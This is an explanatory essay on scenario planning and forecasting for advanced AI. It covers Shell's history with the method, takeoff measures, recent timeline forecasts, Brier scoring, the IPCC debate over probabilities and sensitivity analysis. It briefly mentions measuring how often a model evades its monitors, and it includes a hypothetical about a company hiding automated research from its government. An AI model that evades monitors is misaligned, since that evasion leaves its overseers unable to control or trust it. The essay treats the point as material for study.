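# Scenarios and Forecasts in Planning for Advanced AI

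## Where scenario planning came from and why AI planners use it

Scenario planning is a method of preparing for a future that nobody can predict with confidence. Planners write several accounts of how events could unfold, called scenarios, and ask what they would do if each came true. A forecast, by contrast, is a claim about what will happen or how probable it is, and later events can show it to be right or wrong. Military analysts used scenarios first, and oil companies took them up soon after. People who plan for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted the method mainly because experts disagree about when the most capable systems will arrive, sometimes by decades, and about how fast things will move afterwards.

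### From RAND to Shell

Histories of the method usually begin with Herman Kahn, an American game theorist and futurist. In the 1950s Kahn studied nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that then worked mostly for the US Air Force. He had no past nuclear wars to extrapolate from, so he wrote out ways one might begin and unfold. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), a short history of scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, adds that Gaston Berger, Bertrand de Jouvenel and others developed a similar method in France at the same time. The American school came to attach probabilities to its scenarios, while the French school concentrated on what ought to happen. Shell's planners knew both traditions but followed neither, and wanted scenarios to be plausible above all.

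Shell turned to scenarios because it was dissatisfied with its forecasts. In 1965 it introduced a computer-driven system, the Unified Planning Machinery, which looked six years ahead. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985), the economist who helped create Shell's method, says the system suited a familiar world of "more of the same". Oil projects take longer than six years to pay off, so Shell also commissioned studies of the year 2000 and asked a dozen of its largest companies and divisions to look 15 years ahead. The studies all concluded that the long-oversupplied oil market would turn in the sellers' favour, and that producers around the Persian Gulf would have reasons to limit output. If that was right, forecasts that projected past growth forward would be wrong. In 1971 the company began to try scenarios, which Wack had already tested at its French subsidiary with Kahn's work in mind. By 1973 it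 was recommending them throughout the group and phasing out the old system.

Wack thought that forecasts were often reasonably accurate, and that this made them dangerous, because a forecaster who assumes that tomorrow will resemble today does well until things change, which is when the client most needs help. His evidence came from Stephen McNees of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, who had followed the best-known forecasters of the US economy since 1970. The forecasters did well for more than half of the period but made four large errors, all around recessions, recoveries or sudden changes in inflation. In the summer of 1981, for instance, the median of five prominent forecasts was that the economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

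The 1973 oil crisis established scenario planning's reputation. Shell's scenarios of 1971 and 1972 had described a shift of power from oil consumers to oil producers, and by 1973 its planners considered business as usual implausible. Arab producers imposed their embargo a few months later. Shell had foreseen the kind of event but not its date. In all four scenarios of the first set, producer governments raised their take at a renegotiation in 1975. According to Wack, top managers could not use that first set, and his team had to start again by looking more closely at what the oil producers wanted.

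It is unclear how much the episode shows, because it is one case and most of what outsiders know about it comes from former Shell staff, including Wilkinson and Kupers. They also report that Shell's leaders largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s and that the programme nearly closed at least three times.

### What AI planners are trying to anticipate

RAND, Kahn's old employer, now studies AI as well. Its *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. A timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a given level, and people who compare timelines need to check which level each one refers to. *Quickly,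 There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists half a dozen possible end points for a timeline, including the first system with a particular ability, the first large effect on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

By late 2026 AI had passed the best humans in some fields. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic employees who use the company's strongest internal model estimate that it makes them about 12 times as productive on average, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026).

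Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Writers measure its speed in two ways that sometimes give different results.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the speed of an AI takeoff by the clock time between human-level AI and superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The terms have since been used more loosely. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, counts a surge that takes a year as fast, though it would be moderate on Bostrom's scale.

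In a 2018 essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test for takeoff speed. Takeoff is slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling begins, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without it. Even a slow takeoff would involve much faster growth than today's. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, whereas the world economy has recently grown by about 3% a year, a rate that doubles output in about 23 years. The two cases differ in whether the world gets an unmistakable economic warning before the most extreme change arrives.

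A planner learns rather little from an expert's forecast of a "fast takeoff" unless the expert names the measure, because Bostrom's and Christiano's measures can classify the same takeoff differently. Suppose that AI somewhat short of human level doubles world output between 2030 and 2034. In 2035 a laboratory goes from human-level AI to superintelligence in three days, and output doubles again within a year. This takeoff is fast by Bostrom's measure and slow by Christiano's. Suppose instead that AI reaches human level in 2030 and superintelligence in 2050, but laws keep it out of most of the economy until then. If governments then lift the laws and output doubles in the following year, the takeoff is slow by Bostrom's measure and fast by Christiano's.

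The second example depends on diffusion, the spread of existing capabilities through the economy. A hospital that starts using a two-year-old model to write discharge letters adds to diffusion but not to takeoff. Unlike Bostrom's measure, Christiano's includes diffusion, since AI raises output only where people use it.

AI capability and adoption can move at very different speeds. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel (2026), in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, to expect "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years. That prediction is about capability and doesn't cover how soon builders or schools would find such AI useful. Hanson (2026), in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, argues that AI has made its large gains in mathematics and coding and has made little headway in most other jobs. Hanson, an economist, would expect the total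 wages of software engineers to have risen if AI had made the engineers much more productive, and he points out that they have not noticeably done so. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, expects adoption to come in jumps, because firms ignore a technology until it is useful enough to pay for itself and then adopt it quickly, as studies of electrification and computer-controlled machines have found. On that view, smooth progress in the laboratory could produce abrupt changes in particular industries.

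### Why there is no forecast to plan on

Some of the disagreement among forecasters comes from wording. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median answers were 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They attribute the later date to full automation requiring deployment as well as capability. But Katja Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases, so the 69-year gap probably reflects the change in phrasing more than the time needed for deployment.

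People can agree on definitions and still disagree. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. One example is an assessment of how far AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026 by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Scores on the company's own index of capability had been rising since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it was open to several interpretations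 anyway.

Several forecasters nevertheless revised their forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration as large as the one they now infer from METR's figures.

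The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed position in the same month. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Patel bases the argument on mathematics, where models went from adding four-digit numbers unreliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. Patel thinks they advanced so fast because they could check their answers and practise thousands of times. Results in AI research can also be checked, since a laboratory can test directly whether a new technique makes training more efficient. Patel concedes that AI has so far shown little ability to find profound new questions, but replies that progress in AI has not needed much new theory.

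On 27 November Patel published a discussion between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, about the chance of an intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. In the version they discussed, computing power and most of the data stay fixed, but better AI systems learn to use the computing power far more efficiently, and the loop produces something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil sees too little evidence that the loop would go that far before it fizzled out. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, sums up Erdil's estimate as around 20% before 2029 (Erdil himself said 10–20%) and Kokotajlo's as above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research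 in 2027.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is more sceptical still. In September, Naam calculated that the feedback loop would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) added figures on work inside the AI companies. Models there succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure was adjusted upward to account for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. These figures are stronger evidence against the benchmark charts than against METR's finding, because a researcher who can launch many attempts at once and discard the failures may gain a great deal from a system that fails often.

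According to Smith, the two camps disagree about whether new ideas in AI research get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Tadepalli (2026) tried to settle this with a model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In the model, AI progress feeds back into research in two ways. More capable systems take over a larger share of the research tasks, and more efficient systems do more work per unit of computing power on the tasks they already have. If computing power and human labour are fixed, an intelligence explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve rapidly, and gains in one can't make up for a shortfall in the other. Tadepalli estimates that capability is probably improving fast enough, but that efficiency is so close to the required rate that it could fall on either side. The explosion occurred in 49% of simulation runs.

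Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under half. That estimate gives planners little help, and waiting for a better one is risky because the early dates may pass first. He says a plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about dates but agreed that either of their estimates was high enough to require a serious plan.

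Sarma and colleagues take a similar position from a government perspective. They observe that an official who is told an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether any particular policy would change that chance. They recommend using AI forecasts to structure scenarios, much as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is.

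## How a scenario differs from a forecast

A scenario describes a path from the present to a possible future, offered for consideration and not necessarily because it is likely. A forecast is a claim about the future that can later be scored against what happens. The two can deal with the same event. "There is a 20% chance that an AI company will fully automate its research before 2029" is a forecast. A scenario might describe a company doing this in March 2028, hiding it from its government for four months and then losing a copy of the model to thieves. Its writer may think this sequence of events quite unlikely.

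The forecaster is committed to the 20% estimate, and in 2029 anyone can check what happened. The scenario's author claims that these events could follow from one another, that the people involved would have reasons to act as they do, and that a planner would gain something by thinking the story through. The scenario would not be wrong just because 2028 passed without a theft. A stronger criticism would be that no company could hide so large an electricity bill for four months, or that no planning decision depends on the scenario.

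A forecast helps someone, such as an insurer setting a premium, decide how much to stake on an outcome, while a scenario helps planners find where a plan would fail. Wack criticized scenarios that only assigned different numbers to an obvious uncertainty, such as oil at $20 or $40 a barrel in 1995, because they did not help managers decide anything. A forecaster handles that kind of uncertainty better by giving a probability for each range of prices.

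Many writers use the words more loosely. Kahn and Anthony Wiener kept "scenario" for a course of events and called a description of the end state an "image of the future", but practitioners now apply the word to both, according to Goeminne and Mutombo's *The Field of Scenarios*. *Scenario forecasting*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook from OTexts, treats each scenario as the basis of a forecast, though possibly one with a low probability. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, take nearly the opposite view, that scenario writing aims for plausibility instead of prediction. They asked news consumers, content creators and technology developers in the EU for stories of about 300 words on how generative AI could harm the news within five years. The best tenth earned a bonus for being creative, specific, believable and plausible, but likelihood was not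 a criterion.

### Scoring a forecast, and trying to score a scenario

Forecasters commonly use the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no event, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. A 20% forecast of an event that happens scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If the event does not happen, the same forecast scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. Lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time, so a forecaster who averages more than that would have done better to admit ignorance. (Brier's own version adds up the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles every figure.)

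Forecasters cannot expect to gain by misreporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* and states *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term does not depend on the stated forecast, and the squared difference is zero when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes the probability is 20% and says so has an expected score of 0.16. Rounding down to "it won't happen" raises the expected score to 0.20.

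One poor score, such as the 0.64, is weak evidence about a forecaster's skill, because about a fifth of the events that a good forecaster rates at 20% should happen. A judge needs a long run of forecasts before concluding that the forecaster is good.

A scenario of 20 events, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, has about a 1.2% chance (0.8²⁰) of happening in full. If the author states that probability and the path does not come about exactly as written, which is nearly certain, the score is about 0.0001, close to perfect. The author of a ridiculous story could attach the same 1.2% and get the same score. Parson, Burkett and colleagues (2007), in *Global-Change Scenarios*, a review for the US government's climate research programme, accept that in a purely mathematical sense any one richly detailed scenario has a "vanishingly small probability". A low probability is no reason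 to ignore a scenario. Shell's first four scenarios would all have failed on their dates if scored as exact paths, yet they led to the work that prepared the company for 1973. Readers tend to make the reverse mistake and find a story more likely as it gains detail, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

Parson and colleagues suggest two ways in which a detailed scenario could still have a probability worth stating. Most of its details may follow from how a few deep uncertainties, such as war or peace, are resolved. Or the details may only be illustrative. Growth of 4% a year can stand for any high growth, and a theft in July 2028 can stand for any loss of a powerful model in the late 2020s. The scenario then represents a broad range of similar futures, which together might have a probability of 5% or 10%.

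To score that figure, though, someone has to decide which outcomes count as the scenario. If a company automates most of its research but not all, and an employee leaks the model instead of a thief taking it, has the scenario happened? A forecaster has to settle such questions in advance, but scenario writers usually have not considered them and usually did not need to.

### Three questions about the future

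Scholars have tried to clarify the vocabulary by sorting scenarios into types. *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios* (Hughes, 2011) reviewed 13 typologies and found that none was universally accepted. A common one, from *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson and colleagues, 2006), classifies scenarios by what the user wants to know. Predictive scenarios answer the question "What will happen?", exploratory ones "What can happen?", and normative ones "How can a specific target be reached?"

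Each category contains two types, which Goeminne and Mutombo describe in some detail. Take a government that is planning its electricity supply while AI companies build data centres:

- **Predictive.** It can ask how much power the data centres will use in 2030 if the most likely developments occur, which is a forecast. It can also ask how much they will use if a trade war cuts off the supply of chips, which Börjeson and colleagues call a what-if scenario.
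- **Exploratory.** An external scenario describes what might happen to demand through forces that the government does not control. A strategic scenario describes what might follow from the government's own choices, such as building ten reactors.
- **Normative.** The government starts from a target, say a cap on emissions. If adjustments to the present grid would be enough to meet it, the scenario is a preserving one. If the present system stands in the way, planners write a transforming scenario: they picture a future that meets the target, often 25 to 50 years off, and work backwards to what would have to change.

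Real exercises mix these. Goeminne and Mutombo point out that the UN's climate scenarios have had predictive, exploratory and normative elements at once.

Börjeson and colleagues acknowledge that Kahn and Wiener would have refused to call predictions scenarios, but say they included a predictive category because many practitioners use the word that way. Under the definitions at the start of this section, a plain forecast is not a scenario, and the typology loses nothing by leaving it out, but the what-if type is harder to classify.

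A what-if scenario is close to a conditional forecast, which is a forecast of what would happen if a stated condition held. Lifland and colleagues, for example, predicted a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Their forecast can be scored like any other if that condition holds, but if governments imposed a pause in the spring of 2027, it would be void, neither right nor wrong.

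Goeminne and Mutombo describe a what-if scenario as a group of forecasts that branch at a specified event, with no branch necessarily the most likely. They admit that a what-if scenario can be hard to distinguish from an exploratory one. Exploratory scenarios tend to look further ahead and describe worlds that differ in structure, but these are differences of degree. A clearer test is whether the author gives the consequences a probability and says how to check them. For example, "Suppose China invades Taiwan in 2028" can open either a story or a conditional forecast, depending on what follows.

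Conditional forecasts have two weaknesses for planners who want to know what their choices would lead to. If the condition is a choice between pausing and carrying on, only one branch will happen, so nobody can score the forecast for the other. The condition may also be a symptom of the outcome rather than its cause. Suppose forecasters give a 10% chance of a serious AI accident in a year when the government passes emergency rules, and 4% in a year when it does not. This difference would not mean that the rules cause accidents, because governments are more likely to pass such rules after seeing signs of danger. To compare policies, forecasters need a condition that doesn't depend on the level of danger, such as a court deciding on a technicality whether the rules take effect.

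### Whether emissions scenarios should carry probabilities

Climate researchers have long argued about whether scenarios should come with probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. Six modelling groups produced them from four storylines, which differed in how far the world globalised and whether it put economic growth or social and environmental goals first. None included new climate policies. The report described all the groups of scenarios as "equally sound", named no best guess and assigned no probabilities. It also warned readers not to judge how likely a result was by the number of scenarios that produced it.

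Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, argued in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (*Nature*, May 2001) that a sensible response to warming had to begin with an assessment of how likely it was. According to van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions*, he reasoned that officials need probabilities to weigh risks, that they will make up their own if experts provide none, and that the experts' guesses, however subjective, should be better.

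In July, two members of the IPCC team, Grübler and Nakicenovic (2001), replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and stop trying to guess the most likely one. They thought that societies differ fundamentally from the systems natural scientists study, and that subjective probabilities given in ignorance would only hide that ignorance. Schneider answered that natural scientists also often have to estimate probabilities for things they cannot measure.

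Schneider was right about the users. Parson and colleagues report that many of them assumed probabilities, either by counting scenarios or by spreading the probability evenly across the range. In 2001 two climate modellers produced a probability distribution for future temperatures by weighting every scenario equally. The probabilities this method gives depend on how many scenarios of each kind people happened to write. With 40 scenarios, each gets 2.5%. If a modelling group then adds ten variants of a coal-heavy future, that future becomes more probable although nothing has changed in the world.

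In 2004, when some IPCC contributors wanted the next assessment to include agreed probabilities, *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, by Lempert, Nakicenovic and two colleagues, made a broader case against them. The paper argued that climate policy involves deep uncertainty, in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the values at stake. It argued that people in those conditions tend to believe whichever expert probabilities suit the values they already hold, and that a policy tuned to one distribution may fail badly if the distribution is wrong.

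They did not reject probabilities altogether, although some decision rules do without them. An analyst can work backwards from the decision and ask how probable an outcome would have to be before the choice changed. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage in one possible future. On average it pays for itself if that future has a probability above 5%. People who put the probability at 10% and 40% don't need to settle their disagreement, because both would buy the precaution, but people who put it at 2% and 10% do. Giving users the threshold answers part of Schneider's objection, because they then have less need of a complete probability distribution. It does not help a user who faces a different decision and has no analyst to work out the threshold.

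Parson and colleagues went through the objections to probabilities one at a time and found something in most of them:

- Nobody can say exactly where one complex scenario ends and the next begins, so it is unclear what a probability would refer to. The authors suggest rougher labels in such cases, such as "more likely" and "less likely".
- A published scenario may change the behaviour it describes. They doubted that this mattered much for global emissions, which no reader of the scenarios controls, and noted that a scenario without a probability could have the same effect.
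- Users, and not developers, should judge what is likely. This seemed reasonable to them where a few well-informed users work closely with the developers. For a large and varied public, the developers often know most, and keeping quiet withholds information.
- Social futures may simply be unknowable. They replied that demographers publish probabilistic population projections as a matter of routine, and that a forecaster who knows less can give a wider range. The range may end up too wide to be of use, however, and they thought that nobody forecasts technological innovation well.

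They concluded that the case for probabilities is strongest when a scenario's main output is one number, such as tonnes of carbon, and weakest when the scenario is a complex story with important qualitative parts. By that standard, both sides of the IPCC dispute had a point, since the team began with storylines but most users took only the emissions figures. Someone who reads that annual emissions in 2100 reach 30 billion tonnes of carbon in one scenario and 5.2 billion in another will ask how likely actual emissions are to fall outside that range.

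The objection about changed behaviour is stronger for AI than it was for climate. Global emissions depend on billions of people, but a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and their staff read the scenarios.

Van Vuuren and colleagues tried a compromise between scenarios and forecasts, estimating probabilities within each of the IPCC's storylines but giving no probability to the storylines themselves. Economic growth over a century is hard to predict, but assuming that globalisation continues quickly makes it easier. They drew inputs at random from ranges that suited each storyline, ran an energy model 750 times, and found that emissions over the century could total from 800 to 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon without climate policy. The results are forecasts conditional on each scenario. Users still have to decide how seriously to take each storyline, and the ranges depend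 on expert judgement about which inputs belong together.

The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) set out both positions and described the weighting of different futures as a matter of considerable debate. Van Vuuren later joined a team that asked experts for subjective likelihoods in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2019).

Around 2011 climate modellers replaced the 2000 set of scenarios with four new pathways. The highest, RCP8.5, lay near the top of the range that researchers had projected for a world without climate policy, and it too had no assigned probability. Many studies of climate damage nevertheless called it "business as usual", a label that suggests a likely outcome. In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected that the pathway would require roughly a fivefold increase in coal use by the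 end of the century, and asked researchers to label it as an unlikely worst case. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended it the same year. They found that total emissions since 2005 had been within 1% of the pathway, and considered it a good guide up to the middle of the century.

Part of the mistake was dropping conditions. "What might happen at the high end if nobody adopts climate policies" became "what might happen if nobody adopts climate policies", and then "what will happen". Including a probability might have prevented this, though Parson and colleagues worried that non-specialists would mistake any published distribution for the true one. Even the word "unlikely" would probably have helped.

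### Experts and superforecasters on AI

The case for using scenarios in AI planning rests largely on the failures of forecasting. Corin Katzke made this case in 2024 for Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group. Forecasters usually begin with a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before, and Katzke points out that there is none for a transition to transformative AI. Experts disagree widely, and their answers shift with the wording of the question. Practised forecasters have not done much better. In a 2019 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's forecasts of AI progress only narrowly beat chance, according to one analysis. Peter Mühlbacher and Peter Scoblic, who studied a different set of Metaculus questions, thought that "narrowly" understated the forecasters' performance. Katzke gives the forecasters' Brier score on yes-or-no questions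 as 0.207, compared with the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% to everything.

Katzke's most striking evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on particular risks or superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for persuading one another. After months of debate, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and about 2%. The organisers wrote that they could not explain why "millions of words and thousands of forecasts" had not brought the groups into agreement.

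Katzke concludes that people who plan for AI should also use scenarios and look for strategies that work in several possible futures. The tournament's results support this conclusion, but they do not show that forecasting is useless. Two groups whose estimates differ by a factor of eight cannot both be right, but the disagreement matters only for some decisions. A precaution worth taking at a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe is worth taking on either group's figures. But a planner considering a precaution that is worth taking only above 5% needs to know which group to believe, because only one group's figures justify it.

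Some of the tournament's questions have since been resolved. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. The Brier scores for those two forecasts are 0.95 and 0.84, which are terrible. When the institute reviewed the short-term questions later in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, the superforecasters by more. A set of scenarios probably couldn't have shown this, because nobody could have said afterwards that a scenario without fast progress in mathematics had been wrong.

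However, the review does not settle the larger disagreement, because the institute found no clear relation between people's short-term accuracy and how much long-term risk they expected. Accuracy on questions about 2025 may therefore be a weak reason to trust someone's forecasts for 2100.

Ideally, a strategy would work in every scenario, but Katzke concedes that a real one will probably work in only some. The planner then has to forecast whether the scenarios where it works are more likely than those where it fails, so scenarios can't fully replace forecasts.

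### Joining scenarios to scored questions

Two proposals try to use both methods together. They start from opposite ends.

Sarma and colleagues want governments to build scenarios around forecasts. An agency given a forecast of AGI in 2029 would prepare a response for that case without having to believe the date. The authors do think some inputs to forecasts have predictive value, such as trends in computing power and the amounts investors are willing to risk. They also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under a different investment or diplomatic strategy. Their plans include triggers, which are events chosen in advance that start a response or a review. For instance, if AI systems automate more than half of AI research, planners should revisit the assumptions behind their slower scenarios.

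This is sensible advice for an official who has to act before the experts agree, but people are less likely to check a forecast against what happened if they treated it as a scenario. If the agency uses the 2029 date only to organise its thinking, nobody has much reason to go back in 2030 and ask whether the people who supplied it deserve to be consulted again. Sarma and colleagues are aware of this problem and separately recommend independent checks of influential models against what happens.

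In "A Better Crystal Ball" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2020), Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified the superforecasters, proposed that planners start by imagining several very different futures. Planners then ask what they would see early on if the world were moving towards each one, and turn those signs into clusters of questions with deadlines and definite answers. Forecasters assign probabilities to the answers, so nobody has to assign one to a whole scenario. They keep updating these probabilities and are scored when the answers are known.

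Planners could use Sarma and colleagues' trigger by asking forecasters whether AI will automate more than half of the research at a leading company by the end of 2027. They might have one fast scenario, in which they give this an 80% probability, and one slow scenario, in which they give it 20%. If the two scenarios cover every possibility and forecasters put the overall probability at 50%, the implied weight on the fast one is (0.5 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2), or 50%. If the forecasters move to 65%, the weight rises to 75%. The planners learn this before the event, whereas with a trigger they would have learned it only once the event had happened.

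The arithmetic can also reveal problems with a set of scenarios. If the forecasters say 90%, the formula gives the fast scenario a weight of 117%. That is impossible, so either the forecasters are wrong or the planners have left out a future faster than any they wrote. And if the event is equally likely in both scenarios, a forecast of it cannot help tell them apart, however precise it is. Scoblic and Tetlock prefer clusters of questions partly because a single question rarely separates two futures cleanly.

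Their method depends on early signs that distinguish the later outcomes, and the tournament gives some reason to doubt that early signs can do this. People who agree about the benchmark scores of 2027 may still expect entirely different outcomes afterwards, because they disagree about whether very capable AI would be dangerous. Questions about controllability, such as how often a model evades its monitors in a standard test, might separate those views better than more questions about capability.

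Of the two proposals, Scoblic and Tetlock's keeps the distinction clearer. Its scenarios tell planners which questions to ask, and scored forecasts answer them.

The strictest version of the distinction, that a scenario has nothing to do with probability, is wrong. Parson and colleagues observe that somebody must have thought each scenario in a set likely enough to be worth the time, even if the threshold was very low. Readers know this, so they treat the choice of scenarios as information about probability. The textbook's claim that a scenario leads to a forecast of low probability doesn't solve the problem, because valuable and silly scenarios can both have a low probability.

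Forecasts and scenarios differ in what the author would accept as evidence against them. A sentence is a forecast, even in the middle of a story, if that evidence would be the event failing to happen by its date, or happening much less often than the author said it would. It belongs to a scenario if the evidence would be that the event could not have happened or would not matter. A single document can contain both. *AI 2027*, for example, is a narrative with accompanying forecasts of its main dates.

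This leaves open how much an author should say about likelihood. Parson and colleagues thought stating likelihood mattered least for a small group who work on the scenarios together and can question every assumption. Most AI scenarios appear online, where few readers can question the author. A rough probability for the range of futures a scenario represents, such as "about one in ten" or "very unlikely", would leave those readers less to guess, though an exact probability for the scenario's full sequence of events would be meaningless.

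## How a scenario differs from a sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis is the usual way to find out which assumptions matter most in a forecast of when AI will reach some milestone. An analyst changes the inputs of a model and records how much the output changes. If halving one input moves the forecast by a month and halving another moves it by five years, the second deserves more study.

A sensitivity analysis tests a model the analyst already has, whereas a scenario can describe a world in which that model no longer applies. The two can look alike, as when a planner compares fast and slow AI progress. Scenario planners usually distinguish them by saying that a sensitivity analysis changes only one variable at a time, but that is true only of the simplest kind.

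### Changing one input, then many

The US Government Accountability Office describes the simplest method in *Steps in Performing a Sensitivity Analysis*, its guidance for people who estimate the cost of public programmes. The analyst lists the main assumptions, sets one to a low and then a high value while keeping the rest constant, and re-estimates the total cost each time. Repeating this for every assumption shows which one affects the estimate most.

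A small AI forecast can serve as an example. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated when a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. They call this milestone Automated Coder. The simplest version of their model has three inputs: the factor by which AI currently speeds up the engineers (*U*), the time in which *U* − 1 doubles (*D*), and the speed-up at the milestone (*M*). If the trend continues, the wait is

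*D* × log₂((*M* − 1) / (*U* − 1)).

Kokotajlo's central estimates were a speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 at the milestone. The excess over 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

| Input changed | From | To | Milestone reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | May 2028 |
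| Current speed-up | 2 | 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Current speed-up | 2 | 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time | 5 months | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time | 5 months | 7 months | February 2029 |
| Speed-up at milestone | 20 | 32 | September 2028 |

Most of the alternative values come from the same post, but the seven-month doubling time is only an illustration. A speed-up of 1.2 was the top of the range METR found in an experiment, though METR thought its figures were too low, and 4 was the average answer in a survey of Anthropic's staff. The current speed-up has the largest effect in this table, but that depends on the ranges. With a doubling time of 12 months, the milestone would slip to November 2030, and the doubling time would have the largest effect.

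The table also leaves out what happens when two inputs change together. The low speed-up alone adds about 12 months to the wait, and the seven-month doubling time alone adds eight or nine. Together they add 25 months, more than the sum of about 20, because the longer doubling time applies to more doublings. Both changes could easily occur together, since both estimates rely partly on what Anthropic's staff report. If staff have been exaggerating more and more, the current speed-up is lower than they think and has also been growing more slowly.

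Global methods deal with this by varying all the inputs across their whole ranges. In a Monte Carlo analysis, the analyst gives each input a probability distribution, draws a value at random from each, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show how widely the output varies, and the analyst can calculate how much of that variation each input accounts for.

Sampling many combinations of inputs takes more work than changing one input at a time, but it doesn't always change the answer. Climate researchers tried both methods on 27 uncertain inputs for clouds and other small-scale processes in the Community Atmosphere Model. According to an abstract collected in *Sample records for sensitive input parameters*, the two methods ranked most inputs in much the same order. But changing one input at a time understated the importance of two inputs for convection, whose effects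 were nonlinear.

### What Shell's planners found missing

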